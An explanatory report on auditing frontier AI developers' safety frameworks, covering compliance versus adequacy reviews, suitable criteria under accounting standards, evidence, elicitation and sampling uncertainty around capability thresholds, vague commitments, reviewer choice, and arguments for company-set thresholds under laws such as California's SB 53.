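# Auditing AI risk management: companies' own thresholds and external standards

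## What an audit of AI risk management measures against

An audit of AI risk management examines how an AI developer looks for and controls dangers in its models. The practice is new and takes most of its vocabulary from accounting and information security, where companies have long paid outsiders to check their claims about themselves. So far, audits mainly examine safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which AI risks a company tracks, at what thresholds it will act, and how. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had such a policy in May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies mostly cover catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system.

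Customers, governments and even many of a company's own employees cannot easily see whether the company follows its risk management framework. An audit is one way to find out. But the company wrote the framework, so an auditor who measures the company against it learns much more about whether the company complies than about whether the framework is good.

### Subject, criterion and evidence

Every audit has a subject, criteria and evidence. The subject is what the auditor examines, such as a company's testing of a new model before release. The criteria are what the auditor judges the subject against. The evidence is what the auditor collects to make that judgment, which can include test logs, meeting minutes, staff interviews and sometimes the model itself.

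A verdict like "passed" is incomplete without a criterion, though the criterion is easy to forget. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial accounts, gives a non-technical example. Two people measuring customer satisfaction at the same firm could use different criteria. One might count the complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while the other might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first purchase. Both choices are sensible, and the firm could do well on one and badly on the other.

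When an AI company has just released a model with strong biology capabilities, an auditor could ask whether the company ran the tests its own framework promises, whether its process has the elements a standards body lists, or whether it met a duty in a statute. These questions concern the same company and draw on much of the same evidence, but their answers may differ. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies with the most capable models. They want auditors to use all three kinds of criteria: the company's stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

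Under ISAE 3000, auditors may presume that a criterion is suitable if it comes from law, or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process, as long as it meets the readers' needs and nothing suggests it is unsuitable. They may also use a criterion designed for a particular audit, but they cannot presume that it is suitable and may have to do more work before relying on it.

### Capability, risk and tolerance

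Three terms recur in safety frameworks and in arguments about them. Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is willing to bear to reach its aims. A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm beyond which the organisation does not accept the risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or stop.

In a hypothetical example, a company decides that it will accept almost no chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. This is its risk tolerance. It then turns that tolerance into a numerical risk threshold, such as a chance below one in ten thousand per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. Because nobody can observe that probability directly, the company also sets a capability threshold by promising to add safeguards once a model can guide a person with an ordinary biology degree through making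 a known pathogen.

An auditor can check the capability threshold against test results. Connecting that threshold to the one-in-ten-thousand figure takes a further argument about how many people would try, how often they would fail anyway, and what else stands in their way. A company can also write only the capability threshold and leave the risk it tolerates implicit. Homewood and colleagues point to Meta and OpenAI as companies that define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed. A limit of that sort can loosen as competitors' deployments change, even if the company never edits it.

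A compliance review checks whether a company did what its own safety framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether following that framework would keep risk acceptably low. For Homewood and colleagues, an adequacy review also covers whether the company implements the framework well enough for the risk. In the invented example, a compliance reviewer would look for the biology tests, their results, and the safeguards that should have followed. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether a biology graduate is the right person to worry about, or whether the danger starts earlier, with models that save an expert a few months of work.

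A company could pass a review of compliance with its own framework with a threshold so high that no model will reach it for years. It could also fail over a late document even if its safeguards were excellent. The framework cannot be used to test its own adequacy, so to judge adequacy the auditor needs a normative benchmark, meaning a criterion set outside the audited organisation for what level of risk or safeguard is acceptable.

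### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, an organisation judges its own risks or compliance. In AI, the usual case is a developer that tests its own model and concludes that the model is below a capability threshold. Internal audit also takes place inside the company, but a dedicated function carries it out. IAASB defines that function by its purpose, which is to evaluate and improve governance, risk management and internal control. Internal auditors ordinarily check other people's work, but they have the same employer as the people whose work they check. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation does the checking.

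A third-party auditor may measure the subject against the criterion or check a measurement made by someone else, often the company. ISAE 3000 calls the first a direct engagement and the second an attestation engagement. An auditor who reruns a developer's tests and one who reads the developer's test report are therefore both doing third-party work, but they can miss quite different things.

*Independent Evaluations* (2024) compares self-assessment with outside scrutiny and finds value in both. It is part of a report on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that had asked the public for comments. A company that assesses itself has access to the relevant material, and many commenters wanted it to use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. NTIA also judged internal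 evaluation to be the more mature and robust practice at the time, citing mostly software companies and trade associations, which had an interest in that conclusion. It saw a case for keeping self-assessments private, since a firm that must publish its self-criticism may criticise itself less.

Still, NTIA thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because entities may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and other industries had found independent checks on management necessary. The agency also quoted a comment from the organisation ARC, which took a middle position similar to the later safety frameworks. ARC said that where outsiders could not easily or securely get access, laboratories should at least state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test for them, and what they would do if they found them.

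The agency's list of what an audit should cover included both compliance, meaning whether processes, controls and performance are as the company claims, and adequacy, meaning whether the system has reduced risk to a sufficient degree. For adequacy, it referred to "independent evaluators and/or appropriate benchmarks" but did not supply the benchmarks. It warned that anything styled as an audit would need criteria for both the auditor and the audit. Without agreed standards, it expected that some audits would weigh many factors, and that readers could compare these audits only if auditors disclosed their scope and method.

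### When a criterion is good enough

Under ISAE 3000, a standard for accountants, an auditor must decide before taking a job whether the criteria are suitable. If they are not and nobody will change them, the auditor must turn the job down as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the work. An auditor who discovers the problem partway through must consider withdrawing, and one who stays must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) based its own general attestation standards on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Its standards board proposed revising those standards in early 2026, with comments due by the end of June, according to the Journal's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* (2026).

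The international text lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. A company's own threshold can fall short on any of them, but some shortcomings are much easier to fix than others.

Understandability means that the intended readers can understand the resulting information. A published framework written in plain language mostly meets this requirement, even if a lay reader doesn't understand an occasional technical term.

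Reliability means that different auditors, in similar circumstances, would reach reasonably consistent results. If a threshold refers to "significant help" to a novice, one auditor may take that to mean doubling the novice's chance of success, and another may take it to mean any gain that shows up in a trial. According to the IAASB, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Vagueness has little to do with who writes the threshold. Legislatures write vague thresholds too, and a company can fix its own by naming the test, the score and the conditions.

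It is harder for criteria to be complete, which means leaving out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the readers' decisions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour of AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. A framework that deals only with catastrophes leaves out most of these social effects, which would matter to a school district choosing a chatbot. Even for the risks it covers, a capability threshold leaves out how likely and how severe the harm would be.

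A criterion is relevant if it helps the intended readers make a decision, so its relevance depends on who those readers are. A compliance review is enough for a board member who wants to know whether staff follow company policy, but it provides only part of what a minister needs to decide whether the public should bear the risk.

Criteria must also be neutral, meaning that they produce information free from bias. A company earns money by releasing models, and it can set a threshold just above the level it expects its next model to reach. ISAE 3000 allows criteria written by an interested party, but not purpose-made criteria that would mislead the intended readers. Ideally, under the standard, those readers or whoever commissioned the audit would acknowledge that purpose-made criteria are suitable. The standard also says that the auditor should consider who selected the criteria and how much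 room for bias there is in applying them, and that an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped choose them. For a safety framework, those readers include the public, which generally had no part in writing the thresholds.

The standard also says that criteria may suit one set of circumstances and not another, and that seems the right way to think about thresholds that companies write for themselves. A precise threshold can be a good criterion for judging whether a company did what it promised, but a poor one for judging whether the risk is acceptable, because its relevance, completeness and neutrality are all in doubt for that purpose.

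Under ISAE 3000, a criterion that is unsuitable at one level of assurance is also unsuitable at the other, so a more thorough audit does not fix it. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. US accountants call the first an examination and the second a review, but "compliance review" in the AI literature does not refer to that accounting category. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale for AI audits, the four AI Assurance Levels.

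### Two accounting reports

Accountants already audit companies against objectives the companies chose, as in SOC 1 reports, and against criteria the accounting profession wrote, as in SOC 2 reports (SOC stands for System and Organization Controls).

SOC 1 is for companies that handle work affecting their customers' financial accounts. AICPA's *Introduction and Background* (2017), the opening chapter of the institute's guide, gives the example of a health insurer that processes medical claims for employers who insure their own staff. If the insurer gets the claims wrong, the employers' accounts will be wrong too. So the insurer describes its system, its controls (testable policies, processes and technical measures that change a risk) and its control objectives, which might include paying only claims from eligible people. The auditor then tests whether the controls are well designed and whether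 they worked. According to the guide, management specifies the control objectives unless an outside party does.

The profession does set some of the criteria for SOC 1. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a side-by-side table of the reports, cites the sections of the US standards that contain the criteria for judging the system description and the controls. But management still largely chooses what the controls have to achieve. This is probably tolerable partly because of who reads the report. Only the company, its customers and the customers' own auditors may use it, and they know what they need from a claims processor and can notice a missing objective. Members of the public reading a safety framework are much less able to notice what is missing.

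A SOC 2 audit measures a company against AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). A committee of the institute wrote the criteria and put a draft out for public comment before settling the text. Under the profession's rules, criteria from such a committee are suitable by definition, and the audited company cannot rewrite them.

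The company still has more discretion than that suggests. Under many of the criteria, the auditor checks whether controls work "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 engagement those objectives relate to management's commitments to customers and the system requirements that go with them. AICPA states that the availability objective "does not, in itself, set a minimum acceptable performance level". A hosting company that promises customers 99.9 percent uptime allows itself just under nine hours of downtime a year, while one that promises 95 percent allows itself about eighteen days. Both can receive a clean report if their controls are good enough for what they promised.

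A compliance review of a safety framework resembles SOC 1 in that management chooses the objectives and an outsider tests whether the company met them. Under an AI counterpart to SOC 2, auditors would ask every developer whether it tests for dangerous capabilities, who may overrule the results, and how it protects the model from theft. Companies would find it harder to leave out an awkward subject, but the standard could still let each one decide how much risk is too much.

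## How an auditor tests a company against its own thresholds

Outsiders have rarely checked whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such checks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and partly because no standardised external audits exist. Few companies had promised such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI, for instance, committed to outside validation of its security controls but not to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

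In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal controls and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. A company could hire its auditor a month before it finishes writing the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their audits. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further, requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to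 the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Homewood and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper because they found no practical guidance on conducting a compliance review. The reviewer lists the company's commitments, turns each one into something testable, gathers evidence, tests, grades and reports. Most of the difficulty is in making the commitments testable and in grading.

### Listing the commitments

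A safety framework mixes commitments with background and explanation, so the auditor has to pick out the company's commitments. Some can be tested almost as written, such as "we will evaluate our best model every six months", but others, such as "we will keep catastrophic risk low", are far from anything an auditor could observe.

The reviewer also has to decide which version of the company's framework applies. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. A review of the first five months of that year would cover five versions, including the one in force in January, and would have to measure a decision made in March against the text in force at the time. The differences between versions can matter. In April the company reworded its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research,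 because readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to the progress of AI capabilities, which the company had meant, or to the productivity of researchers. If researchers became twice as productive but had no more computing power for experiments, a model might well cross the productivity threshold without crossing the capabilities threshold.

Companies make promises outside the main framework. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of developers' undisclosed changes to their frameworks, quotes a companion document's promise that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". An auditor who read only the main framework would miss that promise, or might report that the company had dropped a commitment when it had only moved it. It helps to list at the start which versions and companion documents the review covers.

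### Three ways to make a commitment testable

Operationalisation means turning a broad commitment into items an auditor can observe and test. The simplest approach is to do almost none of it and grade the text as written. Homewood and colleagues use the example of a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". The reviewer grades the company's compliance with that promise as pass or fail, or on a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Outside readers can follow the result easily because each grade belongs to a sentence they can look up. But the grade depends heavily on the reviewer. One reviewer might accept an email to two friendly academics as external feedback, and another might not. The company also learns little from a fail about what to change.

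A control framework is more work. The company, or a firm it hires, first writes down an objective for each commitment, meaning a concrete outcome that must hold if the company is to keep its promise. It then lists controls that support the objective. The paper's mock objective is that the safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, remains accurate after the company deploys the model. It has five controls:

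- two named team members monitor the safety case;
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- staff review the threat model every quarter;
- staff hold a meeting about the safety case after each release.

The company puts controls in place under each objective before the review. The reviewer then tests a random selection for each objective, answers yes or no for each control, and notes any deviations. Two reviewers will agree on most answers, and the company can tell from a "no" what to fix. Finance and technology firms already work this way, so experienced people are available. But the controls are expensive to write, and rigid ones can slow a company down when a new risk appears.

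All five answers could be "yes" even as the safety case goes out of date. The monitors might attend every meeting and change nothing. In this procedure, the company or its contractor writes the controls, and so decides much of what counts as compliance. A careful reviewer would therefore also ask whether the controls together are enough to achieve the objective.

Some commitments concern activities that a company can do well or badly, and a yes-or-no question captures these poorly. For them, a reviewer can use a process maturity framework, which grades a process on a scale. The paper adapts a five-level scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors to a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds:

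| Level | What the company does about forecasting |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Little or no forecasting |
| 2. Repeatable | Describes its process, repeats it (for example every quarter), and makes some use of the forecasts in management decisions |
| 3. Defined and managed | Forecasts consistently, considers abilities that might emerge unexpectedly, and fully uses the forecasts when deciding how to prepare |
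| 4. Sustained | Regularly takes outside feedback, tracks accuracy, and updates forecasts when new information arrives |
| 5. Optimized | Consistently performs as well as the best human forecasters, on measures the reviewer can recalculate |

One such measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A company that gave an 80 percent probability to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that forecast, while a company that always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25.

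The company sets a target level in advance, often level 3, and complies with the commitment if it reaches that level. Homewood and colleagues doubt this is worthwhile for a compliance review, because the company must define several levels when compliance needs only one. Their more ambitious suggestions all use control frameworks instead.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

The paper sorts evidence into four tiers. Structural evidence shows how the company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts, board minutes and public documents. Procedural evidence shows how it puts those intentions into practice, and includes process documents, internal reports, request tickets and approval emails. Operational evidence shows what people do from day to day. The reviewer gathers it by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings, reading message threads, or following a piece of work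 from start to finish. Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes test results, logs, monitoring tools and the reviewer's own tests.

Suppose a company has promised to test every model for dangerous biology knowledge before releasing it. The organisation chart shows that someone is in charge of testing, and an internal report dated three days before the release shows that the tests took place. A reviewer with only this evidence would pass the company. Then an engineer mentions in an interview that the team kept training the model after the tests. The system logs show which version the team tested and which one it released, and the reviewer can test the released version to see if the difference matters.

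Deeper evidence costs more and creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 cyber incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They also describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services found a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. AI companies must also protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Homewood and colleagues propose safeguards that are ordinary in other sensitive industries, such as logging every file a reviewer opens, limiting each reviewer's access to what the job requires, and keeping documents in a supervised room. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* offers a matrix for weighing kinds of access against the threats they create, and Brundage and colleagues tie depth of access to their assurance levels.

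Some technical evidence is easy to get, because anyone can query a public model through its API, and the paper rates that access as public. This access is of limited use for testing a company against its thresholds, because a public model may refuse many of the questions that matter in a biology test.

### A score of 44 against a threshold of 50

Testing a numerical threshold seems easy. In a hypothetical example, a company promises to add safeguards once a model scores 50 percent on a test of 100 laboratory planning tasks. The model completes 44 tasks when the company's staff test it, so the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor checks the logs and confirms the score.

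If the promise is about the score on these 100 tasks, the company kept it. But the tasks usually stand for a much larger set of things a user might ask for, so 44 percent is an estimate from a sample. The standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 34 to 54 percent. The model's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be above 50 percent. To bring the top of the interval below 50 percent at the same success rate, the company would need about 265 tasks.

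Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's full ability. A second team gives the same model better prompts, some software tools and several attempts at each task, and it now completes 53. The interval around that score runs from about 43 to 63 percent, so it also includes 50. The two intervals overlap, but the improvement need not be luck. Suppose the model completed 12 tasks it had failed before and failed 3 it had completed. If the two methods were equally good, 12 or more of those 15 changes would favour the retest less than 2 percent of the time. An auditor needs the results for each task to calculate this, which is a reason to ask for more than the total.

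The auditor now has two scores and two intervals, and the verdict depends on what the company wrote in its framework.

| Rule in the framework | Comparison | Has the model reached the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own score counts | 44 against 50 | No |
| The company's score counts, with a margin of 5 points | 44 against 45 | No |
| The company's score counts, with a margin of 10 points | 44 against 40 | Yes |
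| The top of the interval around the company's score counts | 54 against 50 | Yes |
| The best score by any competent tester counts | 53 against 50 | Yes |
| The bottom of the interval must reach the threshold | 34, or 43 in the retest, against 50 | No |

If the framework contains only the 50 percent figure, the company can defend any of these rules, and it will probably prefer one that lets it keep the model on sale. An auditor who thinks a 10-point margin is prudent still can't add one in a compliance review, because whether the company should have had a margin is a question for an adequacy review.

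Who does the elicitation matters as much as the margin. The company's staff have a reason to stop at 44 that an outside team doesn't have. With enough time and money, the outside team might reach 60, and it isn't obvious how much effort a fair test should include. A framework can settle this by stating the tools, the number of attempts and the hours of work, or by naming who runs the test. If the framework promised "strong elicitation" by the company's own staff, the auditor could find that 44 came from a weak effort and that the company broke that promise, whether or not the model's true ability is above 50.

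What an audit finds also depends on what the auditor is hired to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer ran its tests and whether they support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders use their own methods. An auditor hired to confirm would rerun the company's test, get a result close to 44, and could sign off on it, whereas one hired to test robustness would find the 53.

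In October 2024 Anthropic reported where it had not followed its policy to the letter during the policy's first year. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or taking several answers and keeping the best. Tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety margin for scaling that the policy mentioned. The company judged the resulting risk to be minimal. Its own staff found both problems, which an outside reviewer with only the final scores could hardly have noticed.

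All of this assumes that the 100 tasks measure something dangerous in the first place, which is a separate dispute.

### What to do with vague words

Many commitments have no number. A company may promise safeguards if its model gives "meaningful uplift" to people trying to make a weapon, or say that it "may consult" outside experts.

If a company's policy says only that it "may" consult outside experts, an auditor can report whether it did so but cannot fail it for not doing so. Homewood and colleagues quote an example from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also mention that they might involve outside experts, but they do not commit to an independent audit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in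 August 2026, is slightly firmer. It says the company will "aim to subject Risk Reports to review" by outside parties, so an auditor can at least look for signs of an attempt, such as a budget or letters to possible reviewers.

Some conduct would clearly break a promise about "meaningful uplift", but nobody has said how much uplift counts as meaningful. If 12 of 60 novices complete a task with an internet search and 18 of 60 complete it with the model, the success rate is ten percentage points higher, or 50% higher, and both descriptions are accurate. Even a company that wrote its own threshold can have trouble applying it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

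The auditor can interpret the threshold's wording, drawing on the rest of the framework, the company's earlier decisions or common practice, and publish that interpretation next to the verdict. Readers then get an answer and can see what it is based on. But the auditor has partly written the threshold, and another auditor might have written it differently.

Accepting the company's reading is easier to defend in a compliance review because the company made the promise, and its internal documents may well contain a definition that the public text lacks. But staff could choose the definition after seeing the test result. An auditor who takes this approach should therefore ask for a document dated before the test rather than rely on an explanation given in a later interview.

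The auditor can also report that compliance cannot be determined. Homewood and colleagues allow for this verdict, and legislators have proposed to require it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill introduced that February, would have required the auditor to report any "ambiguous compliance" and every instance where the developer's protocol was too unclear to judge. The Michigan Legislature's *Artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025), a bill introduced in June, included the same duty to list unclear commitments. The Illinois law of 2026 came from a different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under its engrossed text, a version from before the signing, auditors report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe material deviations.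 That text has no item for unclear commitments and doesn't define "substantially" or "material". An auditor could still mention unclear commitments in the part of the report on methods, but doesn't have to.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, has objected to an audit mandate, arguing that nobody can certify "meaningful human oversight" while "meaningful" is undefined, and that such audits end up being for show. This is a good reason not to give the company a passing result, but a weaker reason not to do the audit, because an auditor's report that a promise was too vague to break is useful to customers and regulators.

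If there is no earlier definition to rely on, "cannot be determined" seems the most honest verdict, provided the auditor still counts those commitments in the total. Suppose a framework contains 40 commitments, of which the company kept 22 and broke 3, while 15 were too vague to judge. The company could announce that it met 88 percent of its testable commitments (22 of 25), but it could show that it met only 55 percent of all 40. If the auditor left the 15 out of the report, the company would benefit from writing vaguely.

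The better remedy is to change the text before the next review. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments that name the conditions under which a company will consult an expert. Anthropic's 2026 policy has such a clause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent third party will review a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic deems the report "significantly redacted". Once Anthropic has made that judgment, an auditor can easily check whether the review took place. Checking the judgment itself is harder because "significantly", like "meaningful", is open to interpretation. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that Illinois's audit requirement will serve its purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

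### Silent staff and wrong verdicts

Much of the best evidence comes from employees, who have reasons to keep quiet. They may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think that speaking up will change nothing. Many have a financial stake in the next release. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and point out that a model launch or a rising company valuation could have the same effect. If a review shows that a company knew about a harm and did nothing, the record may also help to establish negligence in court. Staff with confidentiality agreements may not know what they are allowed to tell a reviewer. Some employees will move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no trace, which also weakens the written evidence.

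The paper's remedies are anonymous surveys and reporting systems, private interviews, whistleblower protection, and a clear explanation from management of what staff may share. In early 2026, Anthropic updated its internal policy on reporting noncompliance and added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. But anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. If four people ran the biology tests, anyone who reads a complaint about those tests can narrow its source to those four. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. This seems riskier, because someone who will lose a bonus over a missed test has another reason not to mention it.

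Employees may also speak more openly to an outsider. The same paper notes that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior management.

An auditor can reach the wrong verdict even when staff are candid. Homewood and colleagues use "false positive" for a review that passes a company that did not comply, which gives the public and the company a false sense of security. They use "false negative" for a review that fails a company that did comply, which brings it undeserved bad publicity.

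Some wrong passes are bad luck in sampling. If a company has 50 controls and 5 of them don't work, an auditor who tests 10 at random has a 31 percent chance of missing all the broken ones. Testing 20 cuts that to about 7 percent. Other wrong passes come from incentives. Auditors want to keep large clients, and a small auditor may get much of its income from one of them. An auditor that also sells the company consulting or model testing has more to lose. But auditors also have an incentive to protect their reputations, since companies tend to want auditors whom others trust.

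As remedies, the paper proposes that companies give reviewers enough information, or that the report at least acknowledge where the information was insufficient. It also proposes combining reviewers with different expertise and choosing ones who do no other paid work for the company. The last two proposals conflict, because the organisations that know most about frontier models often already test them for developers. The engrossed Illinois text takes a narrower approach to independence, barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbidding payment that depends on the audit's result.

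### Choosing a reviewer and a depth

In 2025, Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm, including the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
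| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, and some are now out of date. Evaluation firms scored low on compliance reviews because they had never done one. Since then, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* has examined a company's risk argument using non-public material and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. That is closer to an adequacy review, which takes different skills from tracing approval emails. But it does show an evaluation firm working with a company's non-public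 material and disagreeing with the company in public.

No type of firm is strong in every area, so the paper favours combinations, typically a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm as subcontractor. The Michigan bill would have required a similar mix, with at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of AI models. Joint teams cost more to set up, and when something goes wrong it may be unclear who was responsible. Law firms have an unusual advantage because attorney-client privilege can protect their findings. This may encourage candour inside the company, but it can also keep the findings from the public.

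In the paper's minimalist version of a review, a Big Four firm reads structural documents and grades the framework as written. The company announces that the review took place, doesn't delay anything because of it, and chooses when to hold the next one. In the comprehensive version, a Big Four firm works with several specialists, uses all four tiers of evidence, and tests a detailed set of controls every 12 months. The company publishes a summary, shares the details privately with customers and governments, and holds back certain releases or training runs until it complies in key areas. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage the minimalist version, or one between the two, for a first review.

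The two versions could easily produce different results for the invented model that scored 44. A minimalist reviewer would find the score in a public document, see that it was below 50, and pass the company. Only a reviewer with technical access would be likely to find out how hard the staff had tried.

Illinois will require developers to publish more than the comprehensive version would. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, a developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary, according to Skadden. Homewood and colleagues would let the company publish only the summary, but they suggest that the reviewer write it, to make it harder for the company to pick out the flattering findings.

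An annual review may reach a model months after its release, when the company can add safeguards but can't undo what users have already done with it. A review triggered by a planned release would catch a disputed score before the release. Staff also tend to behave better when they expect an inspection, and with this timing they would do so just as the risk is rising. But the launch date would then depend on the auditor's answer, so the company would have a strong reason to press for a quick one.

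## The case for holding companies to thresholds they set themselves

An auditor can report that a threshold is weak or vague, but someone still has to decide where it should be. One view is that companies should decide for now, as long as they publish their thresholds and someone checks that they keep to them. Even people who don't find companies especially trustworthy can hold this view, because they may think that nobody else could write better thresholds yet and that checking the companies' own is a good way to learn how.

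Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of the argument in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had outlined a "trust but verify" approach to AI before the law existed. Singer and colleagues argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. Legislators can then use the results to write later rules.

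### What companies know and what legislators could learn

A developer's staff work with a model before anyone outside sees it, and they have the training logs, failed experiments and unpublished test results. This access matters because a useful threshold has to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Whoever sets it needs to know which tests models pass long before they could help with a real attack, and which ones they fail only because nobody has prompted them well.

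A legislature that sets a limit too low makes companies spend effort on harmless models. Setting it too high may be worse, since a company whose model falls below the limit can say that the state considers it safe. Either mistake could stay in the statute for years, while a company can correct its own policy in weeks. California's SB 53, for example, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature apparently doubted that this number would last, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year. Legislators have more reason to doubt a number that marks a dangerous level of skill in biology than one that only decides who the law covers.

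Thresholds that differ between companies can also produce evidence that a single legal limit would not. Suppose one company sets a low biology threshold, and four of its models reach it over two years, but closer study finds that none could have helped an attacker much. Another company sets a high threshold that none of its models reach, yet one user makes worrying progress with a pathogen. A legislature could then set a limit between the two with some confidence. If it had set one limit for every company at the start, it would have learned mainly whether companies could meet it. But the companies' reports are useful only if they are true, so supporters of company-set thresholds need audits as much as critics do.

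The argument is weaker for the rarest and worst harms. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack were 5 percent a year, there would still be a 90 percent chance of two years without one. If the chance were one in ten thousand a year, two years without an attack would be almost certain. A record without attacks is therefore weak evidence about which probability is closer to the truth. Near misses and test results are more informative, but someone still has to infer the probability of a catastrophe from them.

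Official evidence will also arrive slowly. California's emergency services office must publish yearly summaries of serious incidents from January 2027, while New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, write that AI may be able to train its own more powerful successor as soon as summer 2027, depending on whom one asks. They also describe new Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI companies. These proposals would build on SB 53 roughly as Singer and colleagues want, who write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". But Hashim and colleagues link the current alarm to evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it isn't clear how much the disclosures under SB 53 contributed.

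One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Both companies gain from rules that let them choose their own limits, which is a reason to read the report's argument carefully. Still, its main premise, that companies know more about their models than legislators do, is hard to dispute.

### How law makes a company's own framework binding

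A company that ignores a purely voluntary framework risks mainly its reputation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) changed this by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer that fails to comply can face a civil penalty, though it still decides most of what its framework says.

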